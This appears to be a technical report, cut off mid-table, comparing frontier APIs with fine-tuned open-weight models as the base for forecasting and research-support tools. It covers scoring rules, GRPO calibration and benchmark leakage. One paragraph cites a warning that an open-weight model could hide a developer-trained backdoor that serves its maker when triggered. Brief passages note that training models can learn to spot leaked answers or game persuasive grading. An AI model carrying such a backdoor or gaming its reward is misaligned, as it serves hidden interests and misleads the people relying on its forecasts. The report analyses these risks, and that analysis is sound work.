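# Specialized Fine-Tuned Models or Frontier APIs as the Base for Reasoning-Support Tools

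## The choice of a base model and the case against frontier APIs

Reasoning-support tools are programs that help people forecast events, review research or weigh decisions, but leave the decision to the person. Most now use a large language model, a system that learns from an enormous amount of text how to continue and answer text. In this report, the "base model" is the model a tool is built on, though engineers also use the term for a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. A builder can rent a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available, from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or can take a smaller model that anyone can download for free and train it further for the task. Some people who worry about the risks of AI favour the smaller model. They hope it will improve human judgement without paying for the general models that also power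 agents, which pursue a task over many steps by choosing and using tools themselves.

Suppose an analyst in a health ministry has a week to advise on whether to order vaccine against a strain of bird flu. She wants a probability that the strain will spread between people within a year. She also wants a short summary of the trials of similar vaccines, with a citation for each claim so that she can check it. Before the model writes anything, her tool searches news reports and a database of papers and gives the model the most relevant passages to answer from. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short. Elicit, a research assistant whose history is relevant to much of this debate, can search more than 138 million papers.

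A model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Training sets those numbers, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Frontier companies keep their files private and sell access through an API (application programming interface). The ministry's software sends text to the company's servers, the servers send text back, and the company charges by the amount of text. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an existing model further on narrower material, such as a few thousand past forecasting questions and their outcomes. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model. It determines what to search for, puts the same question to the model several times, averages the probabilities and lays out the page, all without changing the weights.

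### Five kinds of base

A builder has at least five options, so "frontier or specialized" is a simplification. The options differ in how much the builder controls and who gets the money.

| Base | What the builder controls | Whom the builder pays |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model, prompted through its API | The instructions, the documents and the scaffold. The vendor sets the price, changes the model and decides when to retire it. | The frontier company, for every use |
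| A closed model, fine-tuned on its vendor's servers | The training examples too, but the vendor keeps the new weights and the builder cannot take them elsewhere. | The vendor, for the training and for every use |
| An open-weight model, rented from a hosting company | The choice of model and of host. If one host raises its prices, another can run the same file. | The host. The model's developer earns something only if it is the host or its licence asks for a fee. |
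| The builder's own fine-tune of an open-weight model | The weights, and so the version, the task training and the place where the model runs. | A cloud company or a hardware maker, and the staff who do the work |
| A fully open model, trained without text from frontier models | All of this, and the training data and code, which the builder can inspect or change. | The same suppliers and staff |

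The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained weights but may keep the training data and code secret, so a ministry that runs the model on its own machines still cannot tell what went into it. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, warns that a model run at home could contain a hidden backdoor, trained in by its developer, that makes it serve the developer's interests whenever a certain trigger appears. Only a fully open model, whose training data and code are also public, lets an outsider search the data for such a backdoor and lets a builder check how much of the training text came from frontier models.

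A builder doesn't have to pick only one row. Elicit uses different versions of ChatGPT and Claude for different parts of the research process, according to Times Higher Education. A builder could also use a small open model for the easy steps and a frontier API for the hard ones.

### The argument in six premises

People who prefer specialized models on grounds of AI risk seldom set the argument out step by step. Reconstructed, it needs six premises.

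1. Specialized models are good enough. They need not equal the frontier. The analyst's probability does have to be better than the one she would have reached alone, and the summary has to include the trials that matter.
2. Their advice can be trusted. Events to which the tool gives 70 per cent should happen about seven times in ten, the cited papers should exist and support the claim, and the answer should not bend towards what the minister hopes to hear.
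3. They are affordable. Training is only part of the bill. Someone has to host the model, maintain it and repeat the work when a better open-weight model comes out.
4. Using them withholds support from frontier development, and withholds enough of it to matter.
5. They do not depend on frontier models by another route, such as training data that a frontier model wrote.
6. Releasing them does not itself help agent builders. A published method for better forecasting could also make an agent better at planning.

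Most of the six premises come in degrees. A model that learned a little from frontier outputs, for example, is a smaller problem than one that learned nearly everything from them. It is therefore too harsh to treat each premise as simply true or false and calculate that, if each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, all six would hold about one time in four. The premises also differ in what follows if they fail. If specialized models are inaccurate, untrustworthy or too expensive, nobody should use them for important decisions, whatever effect the money has. If they are accurate, trustworthy and cheap but the money makes no difference, they are still a good product that a ministry may want for other reasons, but the argument that they are the safer choice for the world fails.

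The premise about agent builders also depends on being able to tell a reasoning-support tool from an agent, and products have begun to make that harder. Elicit now sells a Research Agent, and in July 2026 it announced a service that lets customers' own agents use its functions. A person may still make the final decision, but they are involved in fewer of the steps before it.

### Where the motive comes from

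The underlying idea appears in Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which argues that people probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial potential, but can influence how fast different technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". For example, vaccines should come before engineered pathogens, and defences against destructive nanotechnology before the weapons. He wanted to promote intelligence augmentation and information technology because they can make people smarter individually and collectively, which is roughly the case for reasoning-support tools. But he also wanted to promote superintelligence, partly because it could give advice on policy, so the principle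 counts against general AI systems only when combined with a judgement about which kinds of AI add to the danger.

In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin restates a philosophy he first set out about a year earlier. The name stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He advocates speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack and that spread power instead of concentrating it. For AI in the near term, he recommends building tools, or "mecha suits for the human mind", instead of highly autonomous agents. He counts prediction markets among the technologies that help communities reach better judgements. The essay opens with an imagined pandemic in 2042 in which people carry an open-source assistant that runs locally, a detail that hints at a choice of base model but is hardly an argument for it.

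Ought, a non-profit lab, first built Elicit to help forecasters draw probability distributions and keep track of their beliefs, and later turned it into an assistant for literature reviews. In a summary of its plans, Ought said it wanted AI to do more for research, long-range forecasts and difficult decisions than for persuasion or military robotics. It worried that AI improves fastest where results come back quickly. Clicks can be measured within seconds, while a policy may take decades to succeed or fail. Ought therefore preferred to supervise the steps of the reasoning instead of the final result. Ought (2022) listed "better differential capabilities" as one of two benefits of this approach, the other being that nobody can game an outcome measure that the training does not use. This preference is somewhat at odds with the case for specialized forecasters, because fine-tuning a model on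 questions whose answers are already known is training on outcomes, though that is a natural method for questions that resolve within months.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, makes the broadest version of the case. It lists forecasting and fact-checking tools among the applications most worth speeding up, along with tools for negotiation and safety research. It recommends curating specialized datasets, designing better tests and improving scaffolds, but does not specify whose model the tools should use as a base.

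Hardly any of these writers do. The motive for differential development is well documented, and the step from there to "do not build on a frontier API" is mostly missing. What they say or do about base models points, if anything, the other way:

- Elicit was one of the first partner applications that OpenAI listed, in December 2021, and it used the API for GPT-3, according to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University.
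- Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of Ought, defended Elicit as making AI "differentially useful" for policy work, and quoted the safety researcher Beth Barnes in support. Barnes wanted people to advance AI that helps users understand the world, for example to "support API customers like Ought who are working on products with these goals". This is about as direct as the literature gets, and it endorses a customer of a frontier company.
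- In an essay of early 2022 that the OECD published, Ought noted that several providers of language models had appeared within a year and that such models "may become commoditised". If that were to happen, the choice of supplier would matter much less.
- In December 2025 Elicit reported that Claude Opus 4.5 beat three other models at extracting data and writing reports. All four were closed.

Elicit's founders have trained models too. Show notes for an interview with them, *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, describe their aim as training models that are very good at particular processes rather than general ones. This aim supports specialization but doesn't settle whether a builder should also use frontier APIs.

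Buterin comes closest to rejecting the API, for privacy reasons. He says he is deeply scared that people will come to accept feeding their whole lives to cloud AI, so he runs an open-weight model, Qwen3.5, on a laptop. His argument does not depend on whether his subscription fee would have helped build the next generation of agents.

### The case for the best model available

Supporters of frontier APIs start from the same concern about AI risk. They argue that a tool meant to improve decisions that could go badly wrong should use the best model available. Their main reason comes from Forethought: when AI improves quickly, a few months can separate quite different levels of ability, so keeping up with the frontier instead of trailing it "could mean a big difference in practice". Differential development also depends on timing, because protective uses have to arrive before the dangers they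 address. A builder who spends a year bringing a small model up to last year's standard may deliver that protection too late.

Buterin's experience lends this some support, since he wanted local models to work. He found them good at bounded tasks such as transcription, translation and summarization, but "far from powerful enough" for many of the tasks that matter most to him, such as intellectual work. When Qwen kept failing at a piece of cryptographic code, he sent the problem to Claude, which solved it on the first attempt. However, this is one person's report about general models small enough to run on a laptop. He did not test a model fine-tuned for forecasting or literature synthesis, and a ministry can afford a server that runs larger models.

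Builders of specialized models also risk wasted effort. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* looks for projects that will not get "swamped by the bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake systems built around human expertise. When a new model appears, a builder using an API can switch to it, while a builder with a fine-tuned model has to train again, but some of the earlier work can be reused. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that good datasets stay useful for longer than improvements to one model's scaffold. A well-made set of forecasting questions, for example, can also train the next open-weight model.

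The rival position is that one buyer's spending changes little. Forethought does not discuss API bills, but it asks whether building useful applications hastens the arrival of dangerous AI. It says that tools at the edge of AI research add to hype and investment but also draw talented people away from other AI work. These effects partly cancel, and Forethought expects the net result to be "very small". It adds that when one investor or developer drops out of a promising technology, others may step in. By the same logic, a ministry that cancels its subscription barely affects a frontier company. This argument is weaker for a whole government, or for a funder whose choice many others copy, and the dispute over paying frontier companies is mainly about whether such refusals add up.

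Forethought distinguishes between speeding up a good application of AI and steering which kind of AI people build, which it calls "differential paradigm development". Choosing a specialized base to starve general models is an attempt at steering. Forethought is more doubtful about steering because rich companies often develop the dominant kinds of AI, which makes competing with them expensive, and because promoting a different kind may speed up overall AI progress more than promoting one application would.

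A reader raised a related worry with Ought, asking whether Elicit would speed up AI research more than safety research. Ought replied that if Elicit were useful enough to matter for AI research, it should be just as useful for safety research. It also said it would concentrate on helping safety researchers, which it admitted it was "not doing very well" at the time. This reply is incomplete, because a tool that helps both equally does not change the race between them, and Bostrom had classed such developments as neutral. But a specialized model that anyone can download has the same problem, and its builder cannot choose who uses it.

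Analysts also may not always be allowed to use the best model. *Privacy vs Power*, from the American software research company Galois, describes an intern's project to turn plain-language descriptions of a system into a simple simulator. Current models could do this without great difficulty, but the most powerful ones generally run in the cloud, and the client was a government contractor whose material was largely classified or controlled. If the bird-flu file contains intelligence reports, the ministry may face the same obstacle. It would then be comparing a specialized model on its own servers with a general open-weight model on those servers, or with no model at all.

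## How a small model is trained to forecast

A language model can learn to forecast from past events whose outcomes it does not know. The developer collects questions about such events, gives the model only information that was available beforehand, and asks for a probability. A formula scores each forecast, and the developer adjusts the weights to make forecasts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning, does not require written examples of good reasoning for the model to copy. That is useful because Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that detailed and correct reasoning about future events is difficult to obtain.

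A typical question, from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), is whether the Trump administration would announce before 1 March 2026 that it was suspending or ending its 50 per cent tariffs on imports from India. The model gets news articles published up to 15 January 2026, reasons about them in writing and gives a probability. Later articles are used to determine the outcome. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a "predictor", the model in training, and a "resolver", a separate model that reads the later news and records whether the event occurred. The resolver, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, may sometimes get an outcome wrong, but it never sees the forecasts, so the predictor cannot improve its score by making its reasoning more persuasive.

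### Questions without their answers

Prediction markets supply ready-made questions. On Polymarket, for example, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs, and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of its probability. But people write these questions by hand, so there aren't very many, and they lean towards American politics and cryptocurrency prices. Most also have yes-or-no answers, so bad reasoning still leads to the right answer fairly often and gets rewarded.

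Chandak and colleagues therefore made their questions from about 248,000 news articles. An open-weight model, DeepSeek-v3, wrote up to three questions on each, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. Another model, Llama-4-Maverick, removed questions that the article did not settle, chose the best one per article and rewrote any that revealed the answer. Over 40 per cent of the chosen questions had contained the answer, although the instructions forbade it. The process reduced roughly 745,000 candidates to 52,183 questions.

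Filtering the questions mattered more than having more of them. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting than before, probably because it learned to spot leaked answers. The model did better when trained on 10,000 fully filtered questions than on 30,000 from which the team had removed only the leaks. *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of the same work, centres on this finding.

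Future information can also reach the model through the documents it reads or through its original training data, which may already contain the outcome. A survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, separates these two kinds of leak. Developers address leaks from training data by choosing events that postdate the model. They find leaks from documents harder to prevent. A search engine's date filter is unreliable because publishers edit old pages and later events affect the search ranking. Chandak and colleagues instead used a fixed archive of dated news, and only articles published at least a month before each question resolved. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) keeps web search but filters the results with a list of blocked sites, a check of publication dates, and a judgement on each remaining result by Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model.

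Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, avoided a subtler leak by testing only on questions whose originally scheduled closing date had passed. Among questions of the form "will this happen before the end of the year?" that have already resolved by June, nearly all will have resolved yes, because a no isn't certain until the year ends. A model could score well on such a set just by always predicting yes.

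### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The usual score is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

(p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. For training, developers flip the sign so that a higher reward means a better forecast.

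Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7. A forecaster who reports 0.7 loses 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it does not, for an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 costs only 0.01 when the event happens but 0.81 when it does not, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, if the true chance is q, the expected loss is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

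If a model forecasts probability p for an event whose true probability is q, its expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). No forecaster can reduce the second term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so the model minimizes its expected error by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Many natural-looking scores lack it. Suppose the loss were the absolute difference between p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If q were 0.7, forecasting 0.7 would give an average loss of 0.42 and forecasting 1 would give 0.30, so training on that loss would teach the model to exaggerate.

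The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It rewards the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. In theory, either score leads to the same honest forecast. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with five different proper scores on 7,076 questions and tested it on 965 others. All five improved it. The model's Brier score fell from 0.186 to 0.165 with the Brier reward, and the result with the logarithmic reward was the same to three decimals. But the logarithmic version was better calibrated. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across ten bands of forecasts, was 0.043, against 0.057 for the Brier version and 0.110 before training. Most of these figures come from a single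 training run per score, so the small differences between scores are less reliable than the improvement they share.

### Learning from several attempts at once

A single forecast and its outcome give a noisy training signal, since a sensible forecast can score badly by chance. Most of these developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that other researchers first applied to mathematics. The model answers the same question several times, four times in *Future-as-Label* and sixteen in the largest study below. The algorithm gives each answer a reward and subtracts the group's average. It then makes every word of the above-average answers a little more likely and every word of the others a little less likely. This makes good reasoning more likely without anyone having to grade it.

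After subtracting the average, standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to keep the updates at a steady size. This step does damage in forecasting. The table shows how strongly the update favours the answer 0.9 for the earlier event with a true chance of 0.7, if half of the model's attempts give 0.7 and half give 0.9.

| | Event happens (chance 0.7) | Event does not happen (chance 0.3) | Average push towards 0.9 |
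|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average only | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Also divide by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

With subtraction alone, the rare large loss outweighs the frequent small gain, and the model moves towards 0.7, as it should. Division makes the loss and the gain the same size, so only their frequency matters, and the model moves towards 0.9.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) demonstrated the effect in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, using a logarithmic reward. On artificial data with known probabilities, a toy model trained by standard GRPO learned to answer 1 per cent whenever the true chance was below a half and 99 per cent whenever it was above. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to predict whether turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration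 error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy hardly differed (67 and 68 per cent), so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes in *ALPHABET*, which describes a training method of that name (AlphaBet from here on). For large groups of attempts, and with the evidence held fixed, they proved that standard GRPO pulls the model towards a distorted target instead of the true probabilities:

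q̃(k) = [q(k) / (σ(k) + ε)] ÷ Σⱼ [q(j) / (σ(j) + ε)]

Here q(k) is the probability of outcome k that the evidence supports, σ(k) is the standard deviation of the rewards across the model's attempts when k occurs, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The sum over all outcomes makes the results add up to one. An outcome gets too much weight if the attempts earn similar rewards when it occurs. In the example above, σ is 0.04 for yes and 0.16 for no, so the distorted target for yes is about 0.90. The target is correct only if all the standard deviations are equal. It also changes with the model, and with several outcomes it can flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another instead of exaggerating the favourite.

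In AlphaBet's own training runs it did exaggerate. With a logarithmic reward, the model scored 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it, again with no significant difference in accuracy. (These scores add up the squared gaps over every listed outcome. They run from 0 to 2, and a yes-or-no question scores exactly twice its ordinary Brier score, so they are not comparable with the figures given earlier.)

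The remedy is to leave out the division, as all four studies described below do in their main models. When Turtel and colleagues did this in their 2025 study, the share of forecasts below 10 or above 90 per cent fell from 39.3 to 7.9 per cent, but some answers began to switch between English and Chinese or become gibberish. Penalties for gibberish and missing explanations made these problems less frequent, though some garbled phrases remained.

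### Bad evidence and bad judgement

A forecast can go wrong because the forecaster read the wrong things or because it drew the wrong conclusion from them. Ye and colleagues give this distinction a precise form. Let q be the best possible forecast from everything published by a given date, qᴴ the best possible forecast from the articles that the model actually found, and p the forecast it reported. The average shortfall from perfection is then

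D(q, qᴴ) + D(qᴴ, p)

where D, for the Brier score, is the squared distance between two forecasts. They call D(q, qᴴ) the information gap and D(qᴴ, p) the reporting gap. Suppose the news archive as a whole justifies a 30 per cent chance that the bird flu strain will spread between people. If the ministry's tool misses the reports of infected farm workers, what it did find may justify only 10 per cent, and that is an information gap. If it then answers 2 per cent, it adds a reporting gap. The two squared gaps add up on average over many questions, though not for every single forecast.

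Nobody can observe q or qᴴ directly, but Ye and colleagues ran an experiment that can estimate which gap the training closes. They saved the articles that their model had retrieved before and after training and gave both sets to several models that could not search. The trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06 when both read the same articles. Giving the same reader the trained model's articles instead of the untrained model's improved its forecasts by only 0.011 to 0.016. So most of the gain came from better judgement of the same evidence. The training did improve searching too, since GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model that had no part in the training, also forecast better from the trained model's articles.

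Earlier training did not address the information gap. *FutureWorld* (2026) points out that the 2025 model of Turtel and colleagues received its information in a prepared prompt, so training did not reward it for finding relevant information itself.

### Four trained forecasters

| Study | Starting model | Training questions | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, further trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 10,000 from Polymarket and about 100,000 generated | News headlines from before the forecast date |
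| Chandak and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 52,183 generated from news and 2,000 from the forecasting site Metaculus | Up to five retrieved passages |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 generated from news | Dated news text |
| Ye and colleagues, AlphaBet | GLM-4.5-Air, 106 billion parameters | 1,028 Polymarket events, on 3,965 event dates in all | Whatever it finds in a dated news archive |

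Parameters are the numbers in the weights file, and a B in a model's name stands for billions of them. All four studies tested models on past events rather than in live tournaments, where the answers do not yet exist.

Turtel and colleagues compared their 14B model with o1, then OpenAI's frontier reasoning model, on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. With seven forecasts combined per question, the small model scored 0.190 (lower is better), against 0.202 for o1 and 0.215 for the model they had started from. Its lead over o1 is small but statistically significant, and its advantage in calibration is clearer, with an error of 0.062 against o1's 0.093. Another version, trained with the modified GRPO, scored 0.192, which was not significantly better than o1. The market's prices scored 0.151, better than every model. Even so, in a simulation that placed one small bet on every question, the 0.190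 model made $52 on $433 of stakes, and o1 made $39. Almost all of the 0.190 model's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40 and 60 per cent, which suggests that it can add information where the crowd is undecided.

*Future-as-Label* tests whether training can make up for a model's smaller size. On 293 Metaculus questions, the trained Qwen3-32B scored 0.179 (lower is better), while the untrained Qwen3-235B, seven times larger, scored 0.211. On 500 generated questions the scores were 0.198 and 0.226. Taking the median of seven untrained forecasts gave much worse results than training. But the 32B model started from a low base, scoring 0.247 on Metaculus before training, hardly better than answering 50 per cent to every question. The larger model had not been trained in forecasting either, so the result shows more about how little attention general models' training gives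 to forecasting than about how well the best ones could do it. The three Turtel papers' main authors also work at Lightning Rod Labs, which has a proprietary system for generating training questions, so they may have a commercial interest in the result.

Chandak and colleagues set their model, OpenForecaster-8B, a harder task. Most of its questions come without a list of options, so the model has to name an answer and state how likely it is to be right. With confidence c, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². Trained on that reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 per cent of the time. A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right earns only 0.0025 on average, too little to teach the model to guess. The team therefore added one point for every correct answer, which raised the average reward for the same guess to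 about 0.05. Because the bonus does not depend on the stated confidence, the model still scores best on average by stating the actual probability that its answer is right. With the bonus, "Unknown" fell to about 4 per cent of answers.

On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster-8B had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model fifteen times its size, though several of the larger models were right more often. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, OpenForecaster-8B did much worse than GPT-OSS-120B but better than DeepSeek-R1. The final training run took about 1,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips.

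AlphaBet, from October 2026, is the most recent of the four and the closest to what a ministry would want, because the model does its own research. It searches the archive, opens articles, runs small calculations, and forecasts the same event on several dates as the news develops, with each forecast scored separately. On 230 events from March to May 2026, training reduced GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, scored 0.624 with the same tools. Training on several dates per event accounts for a good part of GLM's improvement, since a version trained on one date per event reached only 0.668. The multi-date version's advantage was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. On a second test, FutureX, training reduced the score from 0.612 to 0.528, but Sonnet still did better, at 0.497.

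A model that performs close to Sonnet 4.6 is not necessarily close to the frontier. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve models on the same 230 events. The best model scored 0.546 and the market scored 0.498, where lower is better.

The AlphaBet team also applied the OpenForecaster recipe to GLM-4.5-Air, training it on fixed passages without search. This improved the Brier score on FutureX from 0.612 to 0.583 but worsened it on Forecast-Dojo from 0.731 to 0.765, close to the 0.771 from giving every option an equal chance. Ye and colleagues attribute the worse result to thinner evidence, because the trained model made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast at test time, while the untrained model made 12.4. The answer format may also have contributed. A model trained this way gives one answer and one confidence, and the evaluators spread the remaining probability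 evenly over the other options. Events have nearly eight options on average, and a strong second favourite gets no more probability than an unlikely one. Either way, a builder cannot assume that a recipe that works with supplied documents will still work when the model does its own searching.

### Tasks that suit this training

Outcome-based training needs a large supply of dated outcomes that arrive soon. The median AlphaBet training question was eight days from closing, and the questions in the comparison of scoring rules had horizons of 7 to 90 days. The health ministry wants to know about the next year. A clean training question of that length must open and resolve after the base model's training data ends, so the first one won't be ready until at least a year after that date. Each new base model also makes many older questions unsafe to reuse, because its training data may include the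 answers. The method for generating questions can still be reused, but the loss of older questions weakens Forethought's suggestion that good datasets outlast other work on a tool.

The task also needs a clear score. Chandak and colleagues graded short answers, such as names and places, by having another model check whether they meant the same thing as the correct answer. They removed questions with numerical answers, and they left out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. A summary of vaccine trials is hard to grade for the same reason, and no later event will show whether it was good.

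The answer format also has to stay fixed, since skill in one format carries over poorly to another. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes-or-no questions, it barely improved at open questions, where it has to name the answer itself. Training on 20,000 open questions did not improve its answers to yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. It needed training on a mixture of the two formats to improve at both. AlphaBet avoids the problem by accepting only questions that come with a complete list of outcomes.

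The analyst's probability fits these conditions fairly well, apart from the long wait, but her advice on the vaccine order does not. If the ministry buys the vaccine and no outbreak follows, the forecast gets a score, but nobody finds out what would have happened without the purchase.

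## Do specialized forecasters match frontier models?

Several teams have reported that a fairly small fine-tuned model forecasts as well as the best general models. To judge such a report, readers need to know which frontier model the team chose, when that model came out, what tools each model had, and whether the events happened before the test. They also need a margin of error, because two models can easily get similar scores by luck.

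Suppose both models answer the same n yes-or-no questions, and d is the specialized model's average Brier score minus the frontier model's. A positive d means that the specialized model did worse. It matches the frontier model if

d + 1.96 × s/√n < δ

Here s is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between the two models' scores, and δ is the largest shortfall the user would accept. The left side is the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true difference. A sensible δ might be 0.01, the average penalty for forecasts that are always ten percentage points away from the true probability. If s is 0.15 (an illustrative value), even two models that have the same average score on the test need about 860 questions to meet this standard. Showing that a difference is not statistically significant is much easier, because a small test will rarely detect one.

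Besides the 14B model of Turtel and colleagues, three fine-tuned open-weight models from 2026 matched or slightly beat a named frontier model. Two come from AlphaBet and *Do Your Own Research*. The forecasting company Mantic trained the third with Thinking Machines' training service and described it in a guest post for Thinking Machines, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*.

| Study | Fine-tuned model | Frontier rival and its release | Past questions in the test | Scores, fine-tuned model first |
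|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | A 14B Qwen model | o1, December 2024 | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.190 and 0.202 (lower is better) |
| Mantic, March 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Metaculus tournament, second quarter of 2025 | 45.8 and slightly less (higher is better) |
| *Do Your Own Research*, October 2026 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 265 from Polymarket | 0.254 and 0.256 (lower is better) |
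| Ye and colleagues, October 2026 | GLM-4.5-Air | Claude Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | 230 events from Polymarket | 0.626 and 0.624 (lower is better, on the scale from 0 to 2) |

Only the oldest result, a statistically significant lead, clearly meets the standard of matching a frontier model. But OpenAI had released o1's successor, o3, the month before that paper appeared. In the later studies, the difference is too small, or the test too short, to rule out a meaningful shortfall.

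### Mantic's fine-tune of gpt-oss-120b

Mantic splits forecasting between research agents, which collect and summarize evidence, and a prediction model. The prediction model reads the summary and describes several scenarios, each with a curve for when the event might happen. It weights the scenarios and combines their curves to get the probability that the event will happen before the deadline. Mantic fine-tuned only the prediction model, on about 10,000 questions. Mantic does not name the models behind its research agents, so a frontier model may have done some of the research.

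The test used Metaculus's "baseline score", a logarithmic score on which perfect foresight earns 100 and answering 50 per cent to everything earns 0. Answering 18.8 per cent to everything, the share of equivalent questions that had resolved yes in the previous tournament, earns 22.3. Training raised gpt-oss-120b from 38.6, below all the frontier models in the comparison, to 45.8, marginally above them. In terms of probabilities, the model had typically given about 65 per cent to what actually happened, and after training it gave about 69 per cent. (These are geometric means, which a logarithmic score implies.)

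Fine-tuning raised the score by 7 points when the model had Mantic's research summaries and scenario tools, but by only 3 without them. The fine-tuned model without them still scored lower than the original model with them. Together, the summaries and tools helped more than fine-tuning did, and they also made fine-tuning more effective. Mantic removed both at once, however, so their separate contributions are unknown.

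A more serious problem is that the training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, while the test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. Later training questions can reveal the outcomes of earlier test questions. For example, a question from September 2025 about whether a government will lift a new tariff reveals that the tariff came into force, and the attached research summary may explain how. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns of such leaks when developers train naively on questions from a period of time. Mantic states that its model had not seen the test questions, but does not mention removing related or later ones.

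Any such leak would help only the fine-tuned model. It may be small, because reinforcement learning rewards the model's forecasts and does not train it to reproduce the summaries it reads. But the lead over Gemini 3 Pro was also small, and Mantic gives no margin of error for it. The result is good evidence that training improved gpt-oss-120b, but weaker evidence that it caught up with frontier models.

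Mantic also looked for the best combination of five forecasts, which turned out to be two from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. A model helps an ensemble if it is accurate and makes different mistakes from the others. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar predictions, so combining them gained little. Removing Grok 4 reduced accuracy the most, followed by removing the fine-tuned model, while removing other models made little or no difference. Mantic seems to have chosen and evaluated this combination on the same questions, which would make it look better than it would on new ones. Even at face value, the result favours adding a specialized model to frontier models rather than replacing them, since three of the five forecasts came from frontier companies.

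### Two thousandths of a point

*Do Your Own Research* trains the model to search as well as to judge. According to its abstract, the trained model "finishes ahead of every frontier model tested". Its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is 0.002 on 265 questions. If the two models' scores typically differ by 0.15 per question, chance alone would shift the average difference by about 0.009, more than four times the reported lead. Its leads over the other three models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash, range from 0.019 to 0.032.

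Answering 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25 and beaten all five models. The team deliberately made the questions hard by keeping only those that the market priced between 10 and 90 per cent, but they were still partly predictable, since the market scored 0.189. On the 104 questions that the market priced between 30 and 70 per cent, the trained model scored 0.274, Opus 0.281 and the market 0.232. The team presents these questions as the ones where training helps most, but they are also where both models did worst relative to answering 50 per cent every time.

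A good score on a single question can mean little, as one of the published transcripts shows. A version of the trained model was asked to forecast, as of 11 June 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. It searched for his positions in the 2024 campaign and listed what he might do "if elected 2024" among its uncertainties. It gave a probability of 20 per cent and, because no meeting took place, earned an excellent score of 0.04.

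The comparison also depends on hiding the market price. Without the price, the frontier models' scores worsened by 0.055 to 0.075, but those of the trained and untrained Qwen models worsened by only about 0.04. Subtracting these amounts gives about 0.21 for the trained model and about 0.20 or better for Opus, so the order seems to reverse when the models can see the price. Hiding the price makes sense for a test of independent research, but an analyst at the health ministry would look it up if a market on her question existed.

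The choice of comparison models also matters. When the study appeared in October 2026, it included no OpenAI model, and its newest Anthropic model was by then eleven months old.

### How far ahead the frontier is

Ye and colleagues tested newer models in Forecast-Dojo, on the same 230 events as AlphaBet. The table combines results from both studies. Every model could search the same kind of dated news archive, and none kept notes from one forecast date to the next.

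| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
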